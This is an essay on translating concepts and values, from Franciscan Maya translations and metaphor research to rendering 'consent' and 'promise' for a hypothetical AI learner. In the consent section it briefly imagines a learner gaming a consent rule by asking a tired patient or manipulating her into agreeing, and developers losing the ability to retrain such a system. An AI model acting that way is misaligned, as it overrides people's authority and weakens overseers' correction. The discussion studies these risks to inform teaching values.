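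From the sixteenth century, Franciscan missionaries in Yucatán combined several of these methods. *The space of translation* (Hanks, 2014) explains that Yucatec Maya had no equivalent for any of their main theological terms. For baptism, one colonial dictionary gives two translations. *Caa put çihil*, "twice birth", describes what the sacrament is supposed to achieve, and *oc haa*, "enter water", describes how a priest performs it. Maya speakers also used *oc haa* for a leaky roof, so the missionaries added the Spanish word *sacramento* to show which they meant.

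The Maya phrase for baptism, "twice birth," explicitly described it as a rebirth, whereas a Spaniard could say *bautismo* for years before a preacher explained that baptism is a rebirth in Christ. The friars used the same Maya phrase for Christ's resurrection, which implied that the two were connected. These added meanings suited the friars, but a rendering can just as easily make explicit something that the teacher would reject.

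Hanks calls the friars' procedure *commensuration*. They and their Maya assistants redescribed each Christian idea in grammatical Maya, and the resulting phrases worked like a currency, which lets people exchange labour for cattle although neither is a measure of the other. From the colonial texts, Hanks infers five preferences:

- The friars assumed that every Spanish expression had some adequate Maya interpretation.
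- They made as many terms as they could from a few roots, so that people could learn them. *Oc*, "enter", appears in baptism and also in belief, "cause it to enter your heart".
- They kept the parts of each term recognisable, as in *chochkeban*, "untie sin", for absolution, which is also a metaphor.
- They tied each term to its proper referent by using it in prayers and other set texts.
- They preferred beautiful phrases, which they thought would move converts more.

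Boidin's (2017) review of Hanks's book on the mission, *HANKS William F., Converting words. Maya in the age of the cross*, adds an example of the second preference, the word for conversion, which consists of "enter" with endings for "cause" and "oneself". Boidin also reports that Christian terms in Guarani, a South American language, show much less of this economy, so not every mission needed it.

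These phrases gradually changed the Maya language. Local Maya governments took their scribes from the mission schools, where friars taught writing, so official documents filled with mission vocabulary. In catechism classes, people repeated prayers word for word. *Converting Words* (Urban, 2011), another review of the book, describes how this repetition became habit, until the new language spread without the friars' help and reached Maya who had never submitted to Spain.

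Hanks finds this form of Maya even in the Books of Chilam Balam, native histories that scholars usually take to be classic Maya. In one passage, a prophet tells people to worship the One God "in the truth of your heart". The passage contains no Spanish, but its phrases come from the catechism. By then Christian Maya no longer thought of their prayers as translations. In the nineteenth century, rebels used this form of Maya against the colonial order that had produced it.

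All this is good evidence that people repeated the friars' words, but much weaker evidence that they understood them as the friars did. Hanks himself, as Boidin quotes him, holds that people reproduced the new vocabulary whatever they believed or intended. There was only about one priest for every 1,600 people, so the friars often weren't there to notice a misunderstanding. Boidin thinks individuals on both sides probably matched Spanish and Maya ideas in different ways. For example, many Maya priests became chapel masters in the missions and may have understood the new post in terms of the old one.

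### Why the receiving language sets the limits

Hanks argues that translation is limited by what speakers can do with the receiving language, not by how strange the idea is. A translation has to refer to the original and paraphrase it, so the receiving language must allow people to quote words, explain them and describe when someone would use them.

Hanks asked Don Ponso, who spoke only Maya, about a phrase that means "come here". Don Ponso described a host getting up to offer a visitor a chair, and soon added that the visitor must already be close by. Bees signal the direction and distance of pollen very precisely, and we can translate their signals roughly into English. But nobody can translate an English sentence into bee signals, because bees can't use one signal to explain another, as Don Ponso did with words.

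On this account, the Maya language could absorb the concept of baptism because its speakers could explain a new phrase using old ones. Hanks complains that Quine's story of the field linguist leaves out this ability, although the man who says "Gavagai" could have explained the word himself. Quine could reply that the linguist would have to translate the explanation too. She would still have far more evidence than she gets from "evet" (yes) and "yok" (no).

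The ability to explain words is only a minimum requirement. A person could explain "enter water" and still see no point in a second birth. A language model trained on human text meets the requirement, since it can define and paraphrase words. A system that only produces rainfall forecasts doesn't, so a teacher would have to extend what it can express before she could translate anything into its terms.

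### Which side has to change

Mexican Spanish took in some elements of indigenous languages, but the Maya language of Yucatán changed far more. Boidin notes that the Maya could neither convert the missionaries nor translate their own religion into Spanish. The Spaniards could even change the facts that a translation depended on. They seem at first to have equated a governor with the *halach uinic*, who ruled a whole region. They soon abolished regional rulers and equated the governor with a lesser official instead.

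*The Concept of Cultural Translation in British Social Anthropology* (Asad, 1986) calls this sort of imbalance the inequality of languages. As *Metaphors and practices of translation in anglophone anthropology* (Gibb, 2023) summarizes it, a language can be weak in Asad's sense because its speakers have less political and economic power, or because people don't look to it for knowledge they want. Translation is then more likely to transform the weak language by force.

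Asad mostly discusses anthropologists, who translate in the other direction, into a powerful language, and can make other people's ideas fit it. He mainly criticizes Ernest Gellner, who held that when Berbers speak of the voice of God they really mean the voice of the people. Some anthropologists defend such readings by arguing that the people being interpreted could accept them in an ideal situation. Asad replies that a Berber tribesman in that situation would have become someone like Professor Gellner. Viveiros de Castro (2015), in *The Relative Native*, likewise objects that anthropologists usually keep the right to decide what other people's meanings mean.

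A learner that knew much more than its teachers could use the same defence. If it translated consent as predicted agreement and people objected, it could say they would accept the translation if they understood prediction better. That might be true, but only because they would have come to think as the learner does.

People might also change how they use their own words without anyone arguing for the change. If hospitals came to depend on the learner's forecasts, they might start to record consent as a percentage on their forms, and after a generation patients might use the word that way too. Paperwork and schooling changed the Maya language in much the same way.

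But strength in Asad's sense isn't the same as intelligence. However much a system knows, developers who can retrain it have more control over its concepts than the friars had over anyone's. They would lose that control if they could no longer retrain the system, or if they came to rely on its concepts so much that they stopped noticing how those concepts differed from their own.

### Rendering "consent"

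Suppose a clinic puts the learner in charge of taking an extra tube of blood from a patient, Ines, for research. The learner models people as a forecaster models weather. It can predict what Ines will say, how much the needle will hurt and whether she will complain, but it has no concept of anything being up to her. It treats her saying yes as one more event with causes and effects. To people who value consent, her answer also determines what others may do to her. Taking the blood without asking wrongs her, even if it does no harm and she would have agreed.

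| Rendering | What the learner gets | Keeps | Loses | Wrongly adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed word | "Consent", to learn from use | Room for the full meaning | Any guidance at the start | Whatever usually accompanies the word, such as a signature |
| Nearest concept | "Agreement I can predict" | The right answer in most ordinary cases | The need to ask | Permission to act on a forecast |
| Same function | A lock that opens only on Ines's signal | Asking first, and her right to refuse without a reason | How she came to say yes | The idea that any signal that works is valid |
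| Simple definition | A few short sentences about wanting, knowing and saying | Information, refusal and changes of mind | Why her answer settles the matter | A requirement that she want the thing itself |
| Controlled equivocation | "Predicted agreement", with a warning that people mean something else | The difference between the two concepts | What to do instead | Perhaps the idea that a predictable yes doesn't count |
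| Bridge by a shared part | "She was asked, said yes and hasn't taken it back" | Conditions that consent normally requires | Pressure, understanding and authority | Nothing, unless the learner takes the part for the whole |
| Integration | A new concept, learned by taking part in the practice | Potentially everything | A quick start | Local habits of the people it learned from |

The nearest concept, a prediction of what Ines would say, becomes more dangerous as the learner improves. A learner that predicts poorly has to ask her, but one that is right 99 times out of 100 has little reason to wake her. Prediction is appropriate when asking is impossible, so doctors in an emergency may act on their best guess about what an unconscious patient would want.

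The lock deals well with a sleeping patient, because it stays shut whatever the forecast. Ines can also lock it again when she sees the needle. But the lock fails if the learner discovers that Ines agrees to almost anything at the end of a long day and waits until then to ask, because a password works however someone obtained it. The teacher might also have chosen the wrong function. If she thought clinics ask for consent mainly to avoid complaints, she might have given the learner a measure of expected complaints, and the learner would have looked for patients who never complain.

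A definition in Wierzbicka's style might go like this:

> Someone wants to do something to this person.
> This person knows what it is.
> This person can say "I don't want this".
> This person says "I want you to do this".
> Because of this, it is not bad if the other does it.
> If this person says afterwards "I don't want this any more", it is bad if the other does it.

The third line is meant to rule out the tired patient, but the learner will interpret each simple word using its own concepts. If it takes "can" to mean *has some chance of*, it will conclude that Ines can refuse even if it gives a refusal a probability of only 1%. "Want" is ambiguous even to human readers, since Ines may hate needles and consent anyway because she thinks the research matters.

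A warning that consent isn't the same as predicted agreement would make the learner hesitate at the right moments. But the learner might apply the warning too broadly and reject Ines's answer because it had predicted what she would say. People who value consent see no conflict between predicting an answer and respecting it. Even if a pollster is certain how a village will vote, the village still has to hold the vote. A learner that understood why would be well on the way to integration.

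Until then, the teacher could combine renderings, as the friars did when they put *sacramento* beside "enter water". She could attach the borrowed word "consent" to the lock, then add that no forecast ever opens it and that an answer doesn't count if the learner picked a moment when Ines was too tired to refuse. The learner could act on this straight away, and the borrowed word would leave room for later corrections. But the learner would be following rules about Ines without recognising her authority. That would matter once it found something the rules didn't mention, such as a way to make her want to say yes before anyone had asked.

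## Explaining a value by metaphor

A metaphor explains one subject, the *target domain*, in terms of a more familiar one, the *source domain*. This can help a teacher whose learner has no counterpart for a value, because the learner may still know about something with a similar structure. When the friars called absolution "untie sin", they gave Maya speakers a name for the sacrament and some idea of what it does, since anyone who has untied a knot knows that untying sets something loose.

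### How people interpret a metaphor

A pupil who hears that a battery is like a reservoir concludes, if she knows a little about both, that each stores energy and releases it to make something else run. She doesn't conclude that batteries are wet. The standard explanation of how people select what to carry over comes from the psychologist Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). It depends on distinguishing attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between things (a planet revolves around the sun). Some relations connect other relations, as when the sun's pull causes the planet to revolve.

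Take the comparison "The atom is like the solar system". Someone interpreting it does the following:

1. She matches the things in the two domains. The nucleus corresponds to the sun, and the electrons to the planets.
2. She drops the attributes. The sun is yellow and hot, but that gives her no reason to think the nucleus is.
3. She carries over relations. Planets revolve around the sun, so electrons revolve around the nucleus.
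4. She prefers relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but she carries over only the difference in mass, because it helps to determine which body goes around which.

The result of the last two steps looks like this:

CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)]

→ CAUSE [ATTRACTS (nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND (electron, nucleus)]

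People may notice a shared relation first and use it to decide which things correspond. They also prefer relations that are connected to one another. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*, and it lets people learn something new from a comparison. Suppose a teacher explains why a warm house cools in winter by saying that heat is like water. Her pupil knows that a pot can have a lid and that water runs out of a punctured pot. The second fact connects a cause with an effect, so he is more likely to carry it over and infer that heat escapes through gaps in the walls.

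He still has to test that inference. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) lists the tests that researchers now generally accept. Each thing in the source should correspond to only one thing in the target, and the inference must not contradict what he already knows about the target. If he has a purpose, such as keeping the house warm, the inference should also help with that.

In one of Gentner's early studies, people wrote down how they interpreted comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb." They wrote mostly about relations, and the more relations they found in a comparison, the more apt they judged it. Some metaphors are much simpler, such as "She's a giraffe," which conveys only that someone is tall.

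### A promise as a debt

A learner that knows only ledgers might understand that a borrower owes a lender a sum by a certain date, that payment ends the debt, and that the lender can write the debt off or sell it, but have no concept of giving one's word. If Owen has promised Ruth a ride to her sister's wedding on Saturday, a teacher might explain this to the learner by saying that a promise is a debt.

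The learner puts Owen in the borrower's place and Ruth in the lender's. The drive corresponds to the sum, and Saturday to the due date. It drops attributes such as the currency and the account number, then carries over the relations:

| In the ledger | What the learner infers about the promise | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower owes a particular lender | Owen owes the drive to Ruth | Yes |
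| Payment ends the debt | Owen keeps his promise by driving her there | Yes |
| The lender can write off the debt | Ruth can release Owen | Yes |
| The borrower can't write it off | Owen can't release himself by changing his mind | Yes |
| The lender can usually sell the debt | Ruth can sell her seat to a stranger | No |
| Money settles the debt | Owen can send the taxi fare instead | Only if Ruth agrees |
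| The debt began with a loan | Ruth must have given Owen something first | No |
| Late payment costs extra | Owen can come on Sunday if he brings a gift | No |

The first four inferences cover much of what it means to have made a promise, and the learner got them from a five-word sentence. But systematicity doesn't exclude the others. In a ledger, selling a debt is as closely connected to the lender's claim as writing it off is. Gentner accepts that her rules depend only on structure, so they can produce wrong inferences as well as right ones, and people have to judge the results afterwards.

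An adult who hears that a promise is a debt immediately rejects the idea that it can be sold to a stranger, because she has made promises herself. The learner knows nothing about promises that could contradict its inferences. The teacher therefore has to ask what it has inferred and correct the mistakes, for example by telling it that only Ruth can collect and that money doesn't settle the promise unless Ruth agrees. The teacher can state both corrections in terms the learner already has.

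It will be harder to explain why anyone minds a broken promise. In a ledger, a default is a loss of a certain size. If Owen stayed home instead of driving Ruth as he had promised, and a cousin gave her a more comfortable ride, the learner would find no loss to record, though Ruth might reasonably feel let down.

### Whether analogies help people solve problems

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak tested how much people can learn from an analogy by giving students a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys only the tumour.

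Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads are mined to explode under a large force but not a small one, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. In the first experiment, the experimenters told these students to use the story as a hint. All ten found the converging-rays solution, while none of the ten who had read no story did.

The experimenters had questioned those students as they worked, which may have helped them. A second experiment therefore used written booklets and 143 students. It also included a story in which the general again divides his troops, this time to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The solution was the same as in the fortress story, but the problem was much less like the doctor's. Of the students who read about the fortress, 76% thought of the converging rays, compared with 49% of those who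 read about the parade and 8% of those who read neither. An analogy therefore helps more when the problems are similar as well as the solutions.

People often fail to notice an analogy that would help them. In the fourth experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones for what they thought was a memory test, then tried the medical puzzle. Of those told that one of the stories might help, 92% solved it. Only 20% of the others did, although they remembered the fortress story equally well. In the verbal experiments summarised by Pedone (2001), about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% solve it with one, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint helped.

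People may be worse at using stories from a laboratory than ones they know from ordinary life, so a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes used films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They had to find a persuasive analogy for a new situation that shared its structure with one of the films. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it didn't. A teacher who has taught a learner about debts therefore can't expect it to think of them when it first encounters a promise, and has to make the comparison herself.

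A comparison can also lead people astray. In one version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The puzzle ruled out an operation, but eight of the ten students who read this version suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, compared with 43% of all the other students. Even the helpful story about the fortress narrowed people's thinking. In the second experiment, 28% of students with no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2% of those who had read the fortress story did.

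### Two models of electricity

Those experiments concern a single puzzle with one best answer. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) examines how two analogies for the same subject affect what people infer about it. Some people think of an electric current as water flowing through pipes, with a reservoir for the battery and a narrow pipe for a resistor (a component that impedes the current). Others think of it as a crowd moving along a corridor, with a gate for the resistor.

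The water model makes batteries easy to understand. Stacking one reservoir on another doubles the water's height, which doubles the pressure and the flow. Placing them side by side leaves the height unchanged, so the flow is the same as from one reservoir. Batteries behave the same way. The crowd model is better for resistors, because two gates in a row hold people up, while two side by side let twice as many through. People who think of water tend to get the side-by-side case wrong, because two narrow pipes seem like two obstacles. One student made this mistake, then answered correctly when the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd.

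In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics answered questions. Seven consistently thought of electricity as flowing water and eight as moving objects. As predicted, the first group did better on batteries and the second on resistors. This suggests that people reason from such analogies rather than merely borrowing words from them. But the groups were small, and the students had chosen their own models, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

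In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught the models to 18 students, replacing the crowd with mice that ran towards gates while a loudspeaker urged them on. When asked about two resistors in parallel, students taught the mouse model said 93% of the time that the current would be at least as great as with one resistor, compared with 63% for students taught the water model. This marking was generous, since the current is actually greater. On a stricter measure, the students taught the mouse model still did better, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

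The prediction about batteries failed. Students taught the reservoir model did no better on battery questions than the others, and on one measure those taught the model with mice did best. Gentner and Gentner found a likely reason when they asked students about reservoirs. The reservoir group answered only 35% of the questions about water flow correctly, so they had little sound knowledge to apply to batteries. In the first experiment, by contrast, the researchers had counted students as using the water model only if they understood how water behaves.

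A teacher therefore needs to check what the learner knows about the source domain before relying on it. The learner with ledgers understands debts well but would get nothing from hearing that a promise is a thread between two people. The teacher must also check that both domains contain the relations she needs, since a model that leads to the right answer about batteries may lead to the wrong one about resistors.

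The teacher could address the second problem by using more than one metaphor. Suppose the learner also keeps stock records, where a shop can reserve an item for a named customer so that nobody else may collect it. If the teacher says that a promise is also like a reserved item, the learner can infer that Ruth's place in the car isn't for sale and that cash is no substitute for it. The debt metaphor would still explain how Ruth can release Owen from his promise. But the learner would need to know which metaphor to follow when the two conflict, and only the teacher can tell it that.

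The limits of a metaphor are easier to state once the learner has matched the two domains. According to Gentner's 2025 article, people readily notice differences between things that play the same part in each domain. A learner that has matched the payment with the drive can record that money will do for the payment but not for the drive. The same article reports that pupils learned algebra better when they explicitly compared worked problems, and that pointing out the correspondences helped eight- and nine-year-olds understand day and night.

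### Metaphors that depend on a body

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people think about abstract subjects largely in terms of more concrete ones. We speak of digesting an idea, as if it were food. Many of these metaphors draw on bodily experience, and people often use them to talk about values. We say that guilt weighs on someone, that a kind host gives a warm welcome, and that a swindler plays a dirty trick.

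A learner without a body has never carried, touched or washed anything, but it may know how these experiences are structured. It could learn from human writing that a heavy load slows people down and that they feel relief when they put it down. If metaphors mainly convey relations, as Gentner thinks, the learner could infer from the metaphor of guilt as a burden that guilt makes ordinary life harder and that confession may bring relief. Lakoff and Johnson would reply that people draw such inferences because of what carrying a load is like, so understanding the metaphor requires the experience.

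Gentner's account works less well for "warm". A warm welcome and a warm bath don't have much of a system of relations in common. They are alike mainly in how they make people feel, so "warm" is closer to "giraffe" than to the solar system. The learner would have to rely on how people use the word.

In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) found signs of this weakness in three of OpenAI's GPT models. They had the models rate how familiar various metaphors were, then compared the ratings with people's. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for metaphors based on psychological traits, such as "Parents are shields", but at 0.60 for those based on physical traits, such as "Some singers are nightingales". The correlation was 0.71 for metaphors that used words for movement and 0.56 for those that used words for sounds.

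These differences are modest, and rating a metaphor's familiarity isn't the same as understanding it. A more informative result is that people's ratings of how easily a metaphor brings an image to mind predicted readers' brain responses in one analysis, while the models' ratings did not.

Lacking a body may sometimes be an advantage. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) compared ideas from people and language models that had been prompted to borrow from another domain. The researchers rated 1,400 ideas by whether they borrowed surface features or underlying structure. People mostly borrowed surface features and used more words about the senses and movement, while the models mostly borrowed structures and functions. Gentner found that people look for relations, but her participants were interpreting comparisons that someone else had made, so the two findings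 are compatible. The 2026 results suggest that a language model might learn well from "a promise is a debt" even if it learned poorly from "a warm welcome". A learner that had never read about bodies would have no basis for understanding the second phrase.

### How well language models interpret metaphors

Early tests mostly used *conventional metaphors*, which are so familiar that people can understand them without thinking of the comparison. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4o found every metaphor in 74% of a set of sentences from Lakoff and Johnson's book. Models may have read many such sentences in training, so a teacher who wants to explain an unfamiliar value will learn more from tests with new metaphors.

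In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) adapted 130 metaphors that people had invented and asked open models to judge paraphrases of them. For example, "The politician is transparent" is a good paraphrase of "The politician is glass" and a bad one of "The politician is a wall". The models were right 70% to 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In each of the four families tested, the larger model did better than the smaller one.

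Li and colleagues also looked for activity inside the models that distinguishes metaphorical from literal uses of a word, as in "warm welcome" and "warm coffee". When they replaced this activity in two of the smaller models, the models' labels switched between "literal" and "metaphoric" in about 80% of new cases. A teacher with access to a learner's activations might use a similar method to check whether the learner had taken "a promise is a debt" literally. So far the method works on short sentences with metaphorical nouns and adjectives. They left out verbs because the models weren't good enough at them.

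*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona, 2025) is more sceptical. Models answered questions about metaphorical passages, and their success depended more on sentence length and on how many words the texts shared than on the metaphors. Sanchez-Bayona concludes that the apparent understanding comes from a combination of such surface features, examples in the prompt and knowledge of language. The effect of shared words is evidence against understanding, because it shows that a model can reach a right answer without working out the comparison. The small effect of metaphor isn't, since a reader who understood metaphors perfectly would also do about as well with them as without them.

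*M³R-Bench* (2026) tests the comparison more directly, using 1,000 metaphors that combine an image with text. For each one, a model must identify the source domain, the target domain and the feeling conveyed. Existing models often ignored the image, relied on superficial cues in the text and matched the wrong domains. A model the researchers trained for the task did better but still had much room for improvement.

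Models have improved quickly at analogies. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) recounts an earlier comparison in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than 136 people. The models did particularly badly on letter-sequence puzzles when the testers shuffled the alphabet, which suggests that they relied on familiar patterns. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), people correctly identified which of two stories was truly analogous to a third 84.7% of the time. Larger models came close to a perfect score when they first wrote hints for themselves, although four of the problems were much harder for them than for people. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) adds that models can represent the relation between two things as well as the things themselves, which structure mapping requires.

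Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. The tests also mostly check whether a model finds the right meaning, but a teacher of values also needs to know whether it rejects the wrong inferences. If she told a language model that a promise is a debt and asked whether Ruth may sell her seat, it would almost certainly say no, but its training text includes so much about promises that it wouldn't have needed the metaphor. To find out what a model can learn from a metaphor, she would have to use one to explain a value that its training text didn't cover.

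## How metaphors distort what is meant

A learner who hears that a promise is a debt may conclude that Ruth can sell the ride Owen promised her. The teacher can easily correct this mistake, because it shows as soon as she asks about the ride. Other mistakes are harder to notice. People can mistake a figure of speech for a belief about how the world works, and build on the error for generations. A metaphor can also change someone's judgement without her knowing why. A metaphor in an AI system's training text may even help a bad lesson about one subject spread to others.

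### How a verb became a substance

The word *mana* reached anthropology in 1891, when the missionary Robert Codrington wrote that Melanesians believed in a power or influence that could attach to people and things. Later writers compared it to electricity, or to a liquid in which leaders and sacred objects had soaked. Keesing, one of the strongest critics of this account, had once believed it himself. In *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts* (1989), he describes how he learned it as an anthropologist and took it with him to Malaita, in Solomon Islands, where he studied the Kwaio people.

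The word is *nanama* in Kwaio and *mamana* in the north of the island. Speakers use it in three ways:

- Its basic form is a verb for a state, meaning "be effective", "be true" or "be successful".
- With a preposition, it is a verb for what ancestors do for the living. In the prayer *nanama fa-meeru*, Kwaio people ask their ancestors to support them.
- It becomes a noun only with an added ending, which works like the "-ness" that turns "hot" into "hotness".

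Across the Pacific, people typically use "mana" as a verb to say that medicine or magic succeeds, much as an English speaker says that a key works when it opens the door, without supposing that the key contains a quantity of working. But anthropologists on Malaita translated the verb as a noun, then took the noun to name an invisible substance. One wrote that mana had its "depository in the altars".

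Keesing had made this mistake for years. He noticed that he had been translating verbs as nouns when he went back to his tapes to write a book on Kwaio religion, after he had published a Kwaio dictionary. In *Some Problems in the Study of Oceanic Religion*, Keesing (1992) describes how even a native speaker, a Solomon Islander with some training in anthropology, mistranslated a prayer from his own language. He wrote "give mana to my words" where the original means "make these words of mine mana".

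The most striking example comes from the Fataleka of northern Malaita. Remo Guidieri translated one of their sentences as "The truth speaks, and it scatters the embers of the fire". He explained that truth is like a powerful breath that falls on a living hearth and settles in the heat of thought and memory. When Keesing read the sentence to Fataleka speakers, they told him it means "The ancestor comes and talks to him". Guidieri had apparently confused *fua-na*, "to him", with *fua-na ere*, "embers of the fire". He had also missed that people making a sacrifice may use the noun he translated as "truth" to refer respectfully to the ancestor they are addressing.

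### Luck, dignity and other things people "have"

Keesing compares mana with luck. English speakers say that some people have all the luck, that their own has run out, or that luck was with them today. A foreign anthropologist who took these phrases literally might report that English speakers believe luck is a substance that is also a person. Some people carry a rabbit's foot, but they have different ideas about how it works, or none at all.

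There is good evidence that mana was often like this. A healer in Papua New Guinea and another in Fiji each told a researcher "My hands are mana", though their languages separated about 4,000 years ago. On the island of Tikopia, the anthropologist Raymond Firth repeatedly asked what the word meant apart from the crops and fish people pointed to as evidence of it. They insisted that the crops and fish *were* mana. On Guadalcanal, another anthropologist found that nobody knew how mana worked, and gathered that nobody had wondered until he asked.

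In parts of Polynesia, particularly New Zealand and Hawaii, people seem to have come to think of mana as a medium of sacred power. Keesing suggests that priests there developed a theory connecting their chiefs to the gods. *Métaphores conventionnelles et métaphysiques anthropologiques* (Keesing 1996), the French translation of a 1985 article, describes how this can happen. People talk about something obscure in terms of something familiar, then act out the comparison in a ritual, and eventually someone builds a theory to explain the ritual. Keesing thinks a belief may often come after the phrase that seems to express it, whereas we tend to assume that a phrase such as "a broken heart" survives from an old belief about the body.

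Value words in English can be misread in the same way. We say that everyone has dignity, and that cruel guards strip prisoners of it. A learner that took these sentences literally would look for a quantity that one person can lose and another can gain. It might decide that a prison could make up for humiliating one man by treating another with twice the usual respect. No one who uses the word would accept that, but the learner could not tell this from the sentences it had read.

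### Replies to Keesing

In a reply published with Keesing's article, Guidieri conceded that his knowledge of Fataleka left room for errors of detail, such as the confusion over the embers, but he defended his larger interpretation. He argued that every culture has specialised ways of speaking alongside its everyday talk, and that "charity" does not mean the same thing to a priest as it does in a newspaper. To deny this of the Fataleka, he said, is to treat them as people who can't think beyond immediate needs. Keesing answered that his own work had long described the philosophers among the Kwaio. Guidieri is right that a priest may hold a doctrine his neighbours have never heard of. But he would have to show that Fataleka priests held this one, and the sentence he read as being about embers can't show that because it doesn't mention them.

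The linguist Paul Newman doubted that the grammar mattered. Dictionary makers often find that a noun in one language corresponds to a verb in another, and we have no reason to think this changes what speakers have in mind. This is a fair warning against inferring what people believe from parts of speech. It doesn't support the idea of an invisible substance, though, because anthropologists had no better evidence for that idea than a word they had mistaken for a noun.

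George Lakoff's reply is the most useful to a teacher. He and Mark Johnson had written about an Iranian student in Berkeley who kept hearing the phrase "the solution of my problems". The student pictured a large, bubbling vessel of liquid containing all of a person's problems, and thought this a beautifully sane metaphor. He was disappointed to learn that nobody else in Berkeley thought of it that way. Keesing told the story to warn against inferring beliefs from language, but Lakoff concluded that someone trained to look for the right linguistic evidence would not have made the mistake.

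Lakoff looks for several kinds of evidence that a metaphor affects how people think. Many words from the source domain should have matching senses in the target domain, and people should draw matching inferences in both. Poets may extend the metaphor, experiments may detect it, and it may explain how words changed their meanings. If people in Berkeley thought of problems as dissolved in liquid, we would expect them to talk about stirring the mixture, or about old problems settling out when it cooled, but they don't talk this way.

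He also points out that a metaphor can guide people who don't believe it. Governments often make foreign policy as though each country were a single person with its own interests, though nobody thinks a country is a person. An interpreter therefore shouldn't assume that a phrase must be either a doctrine or an empty habit of speech. Keesing agreed with most of this. As a safeguard, he looked for evidence outside language, in what people do and how they explain themselves, before crediting them with a theory.

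### Taking a belief for a figure of speech

An interpreter who applies Keesing's lesson too broadly may make the opposite mistake and treat a literal belief as a metaphor. Sandor (1986), in *Metaphor and Belief*, complains that anthropologists often do this when they can't believe what they hear, to make the speaker seem reasonable. His main example is the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific coast of Canada. According to the anthropologist Stanley Walens, they regard salmon as people who live in houses at the bottom of the western sea and put on masks that make them look like fish. Walens calls the masks metaphors. Sandor objects that a statement is a metaphor only if the speaker recognises that it isn't literally true, and that the Kwakiutl meant what they said.

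Sandor adds that "is" can express several relations. "The Kwakiutl are salmon" could mean that the two are identical, that one is a kind of the other, or that both belong to some larger whole. We accept the last relation between a caterpillar and a butterfly, which are different stages of one animal that everyday English has no name for. Someone who took "the caterpillar is the butterfly" as poetry would miss that it describes a real relation between them.

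The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in *Nuer Religion* (1956) that they say twins are birds. He explained that the Nuer see both as having a special connection with God, birds because they fly in the sky and twins because God shows himself in a double birth. The Nuer don't mean that twins are literally birds, but they also don't say merely that twins are *like* birds. Evans-Pritchard thought the statement relates both twins and birds to God, and makes little sense to someone who considers only twins and birds.

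Claude Lévi-Strauss treated the Nuer saying that twins are birds as an analogy, in which twins stand between God and other human beings much as birds that stay near the ground stand between the sky and the earth. Sandor's distinctions suggest a more literal reading. If twins and birds are both children of God, the Nuer are putting them in the same class, and the sentence is as literal as "whales are mammals", though it will still sound like a metaphor to someone who doesn't believe in that class.

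How people act is some evidence of what they mean. Nuer twins avoid eating birds and their eggs, and when an infant twin dies, the family says that it has flown away and leaves the body in a tree. The Nuer therefore act on this saying more than most English speakers act on what they say about luck. But Keesing warns that people can also act out a comparison they know to be one. Even if the Kwaio, who call powerful ancestors "hot", used fire in a ritual to make those ancestors act, he says, this would not prove that they had a theory of how ancestral heat works.

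Asking people directly doesn't always settle the matter either. Sandor recalls a Kwakiutl shaman who told the anthropologist Franz Boas about the same events four times over many years. In the first version, a killer whale in human form brought him news of a sick man. Later he said the messenger had been a human spy who used the name Killer Whale. Boas knew that people liked to appear rational to white visitors, who scorned such beliefs, and that the authorities persecuted many related practices. By the end, it was impossible to say how much the shaman had ever believed.

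A teacher who takes a learner's figure of speech literally credits the learner with a belief it doesn't have, and may waste time arguing against it. If she mistakes a belief for a figure of speech, she will think that they agree when they don't. For example, if a community says that the river is its grandmother and she hears this as a colourful way to express affection, she might offer the community money to let her dam the river.

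### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor may affect people's decisions even when they recognise it as a metaphor. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. In one experiment, the versions differed by a single word. Some people read that crime was a beast ravaging the city, and others read that it was a virus. They all saw the same statistics and then said what the city should do.

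Of those who read about a beast, 71% wanted more enforcement, such as extra police and prisons, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. The others tended to suggest treating the causes, for example by improving schools. Most people said the statistics had influenced them, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor. The word had little effect when readers saw it only in a separate task beforehand or at the end of the report. This suggests the metaphor influenced how people interpreted the facts as they read.

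Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers tried to repeat the result in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version with no metaphor, to tell whether the beast metaphor made readers harsher or the virus metaphor made them milder. They also removed other metaphors, such as the city's weakened defences, from some versions. In two of their four experiments, they asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the report. They found no difference between the effects of the two metaphors. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

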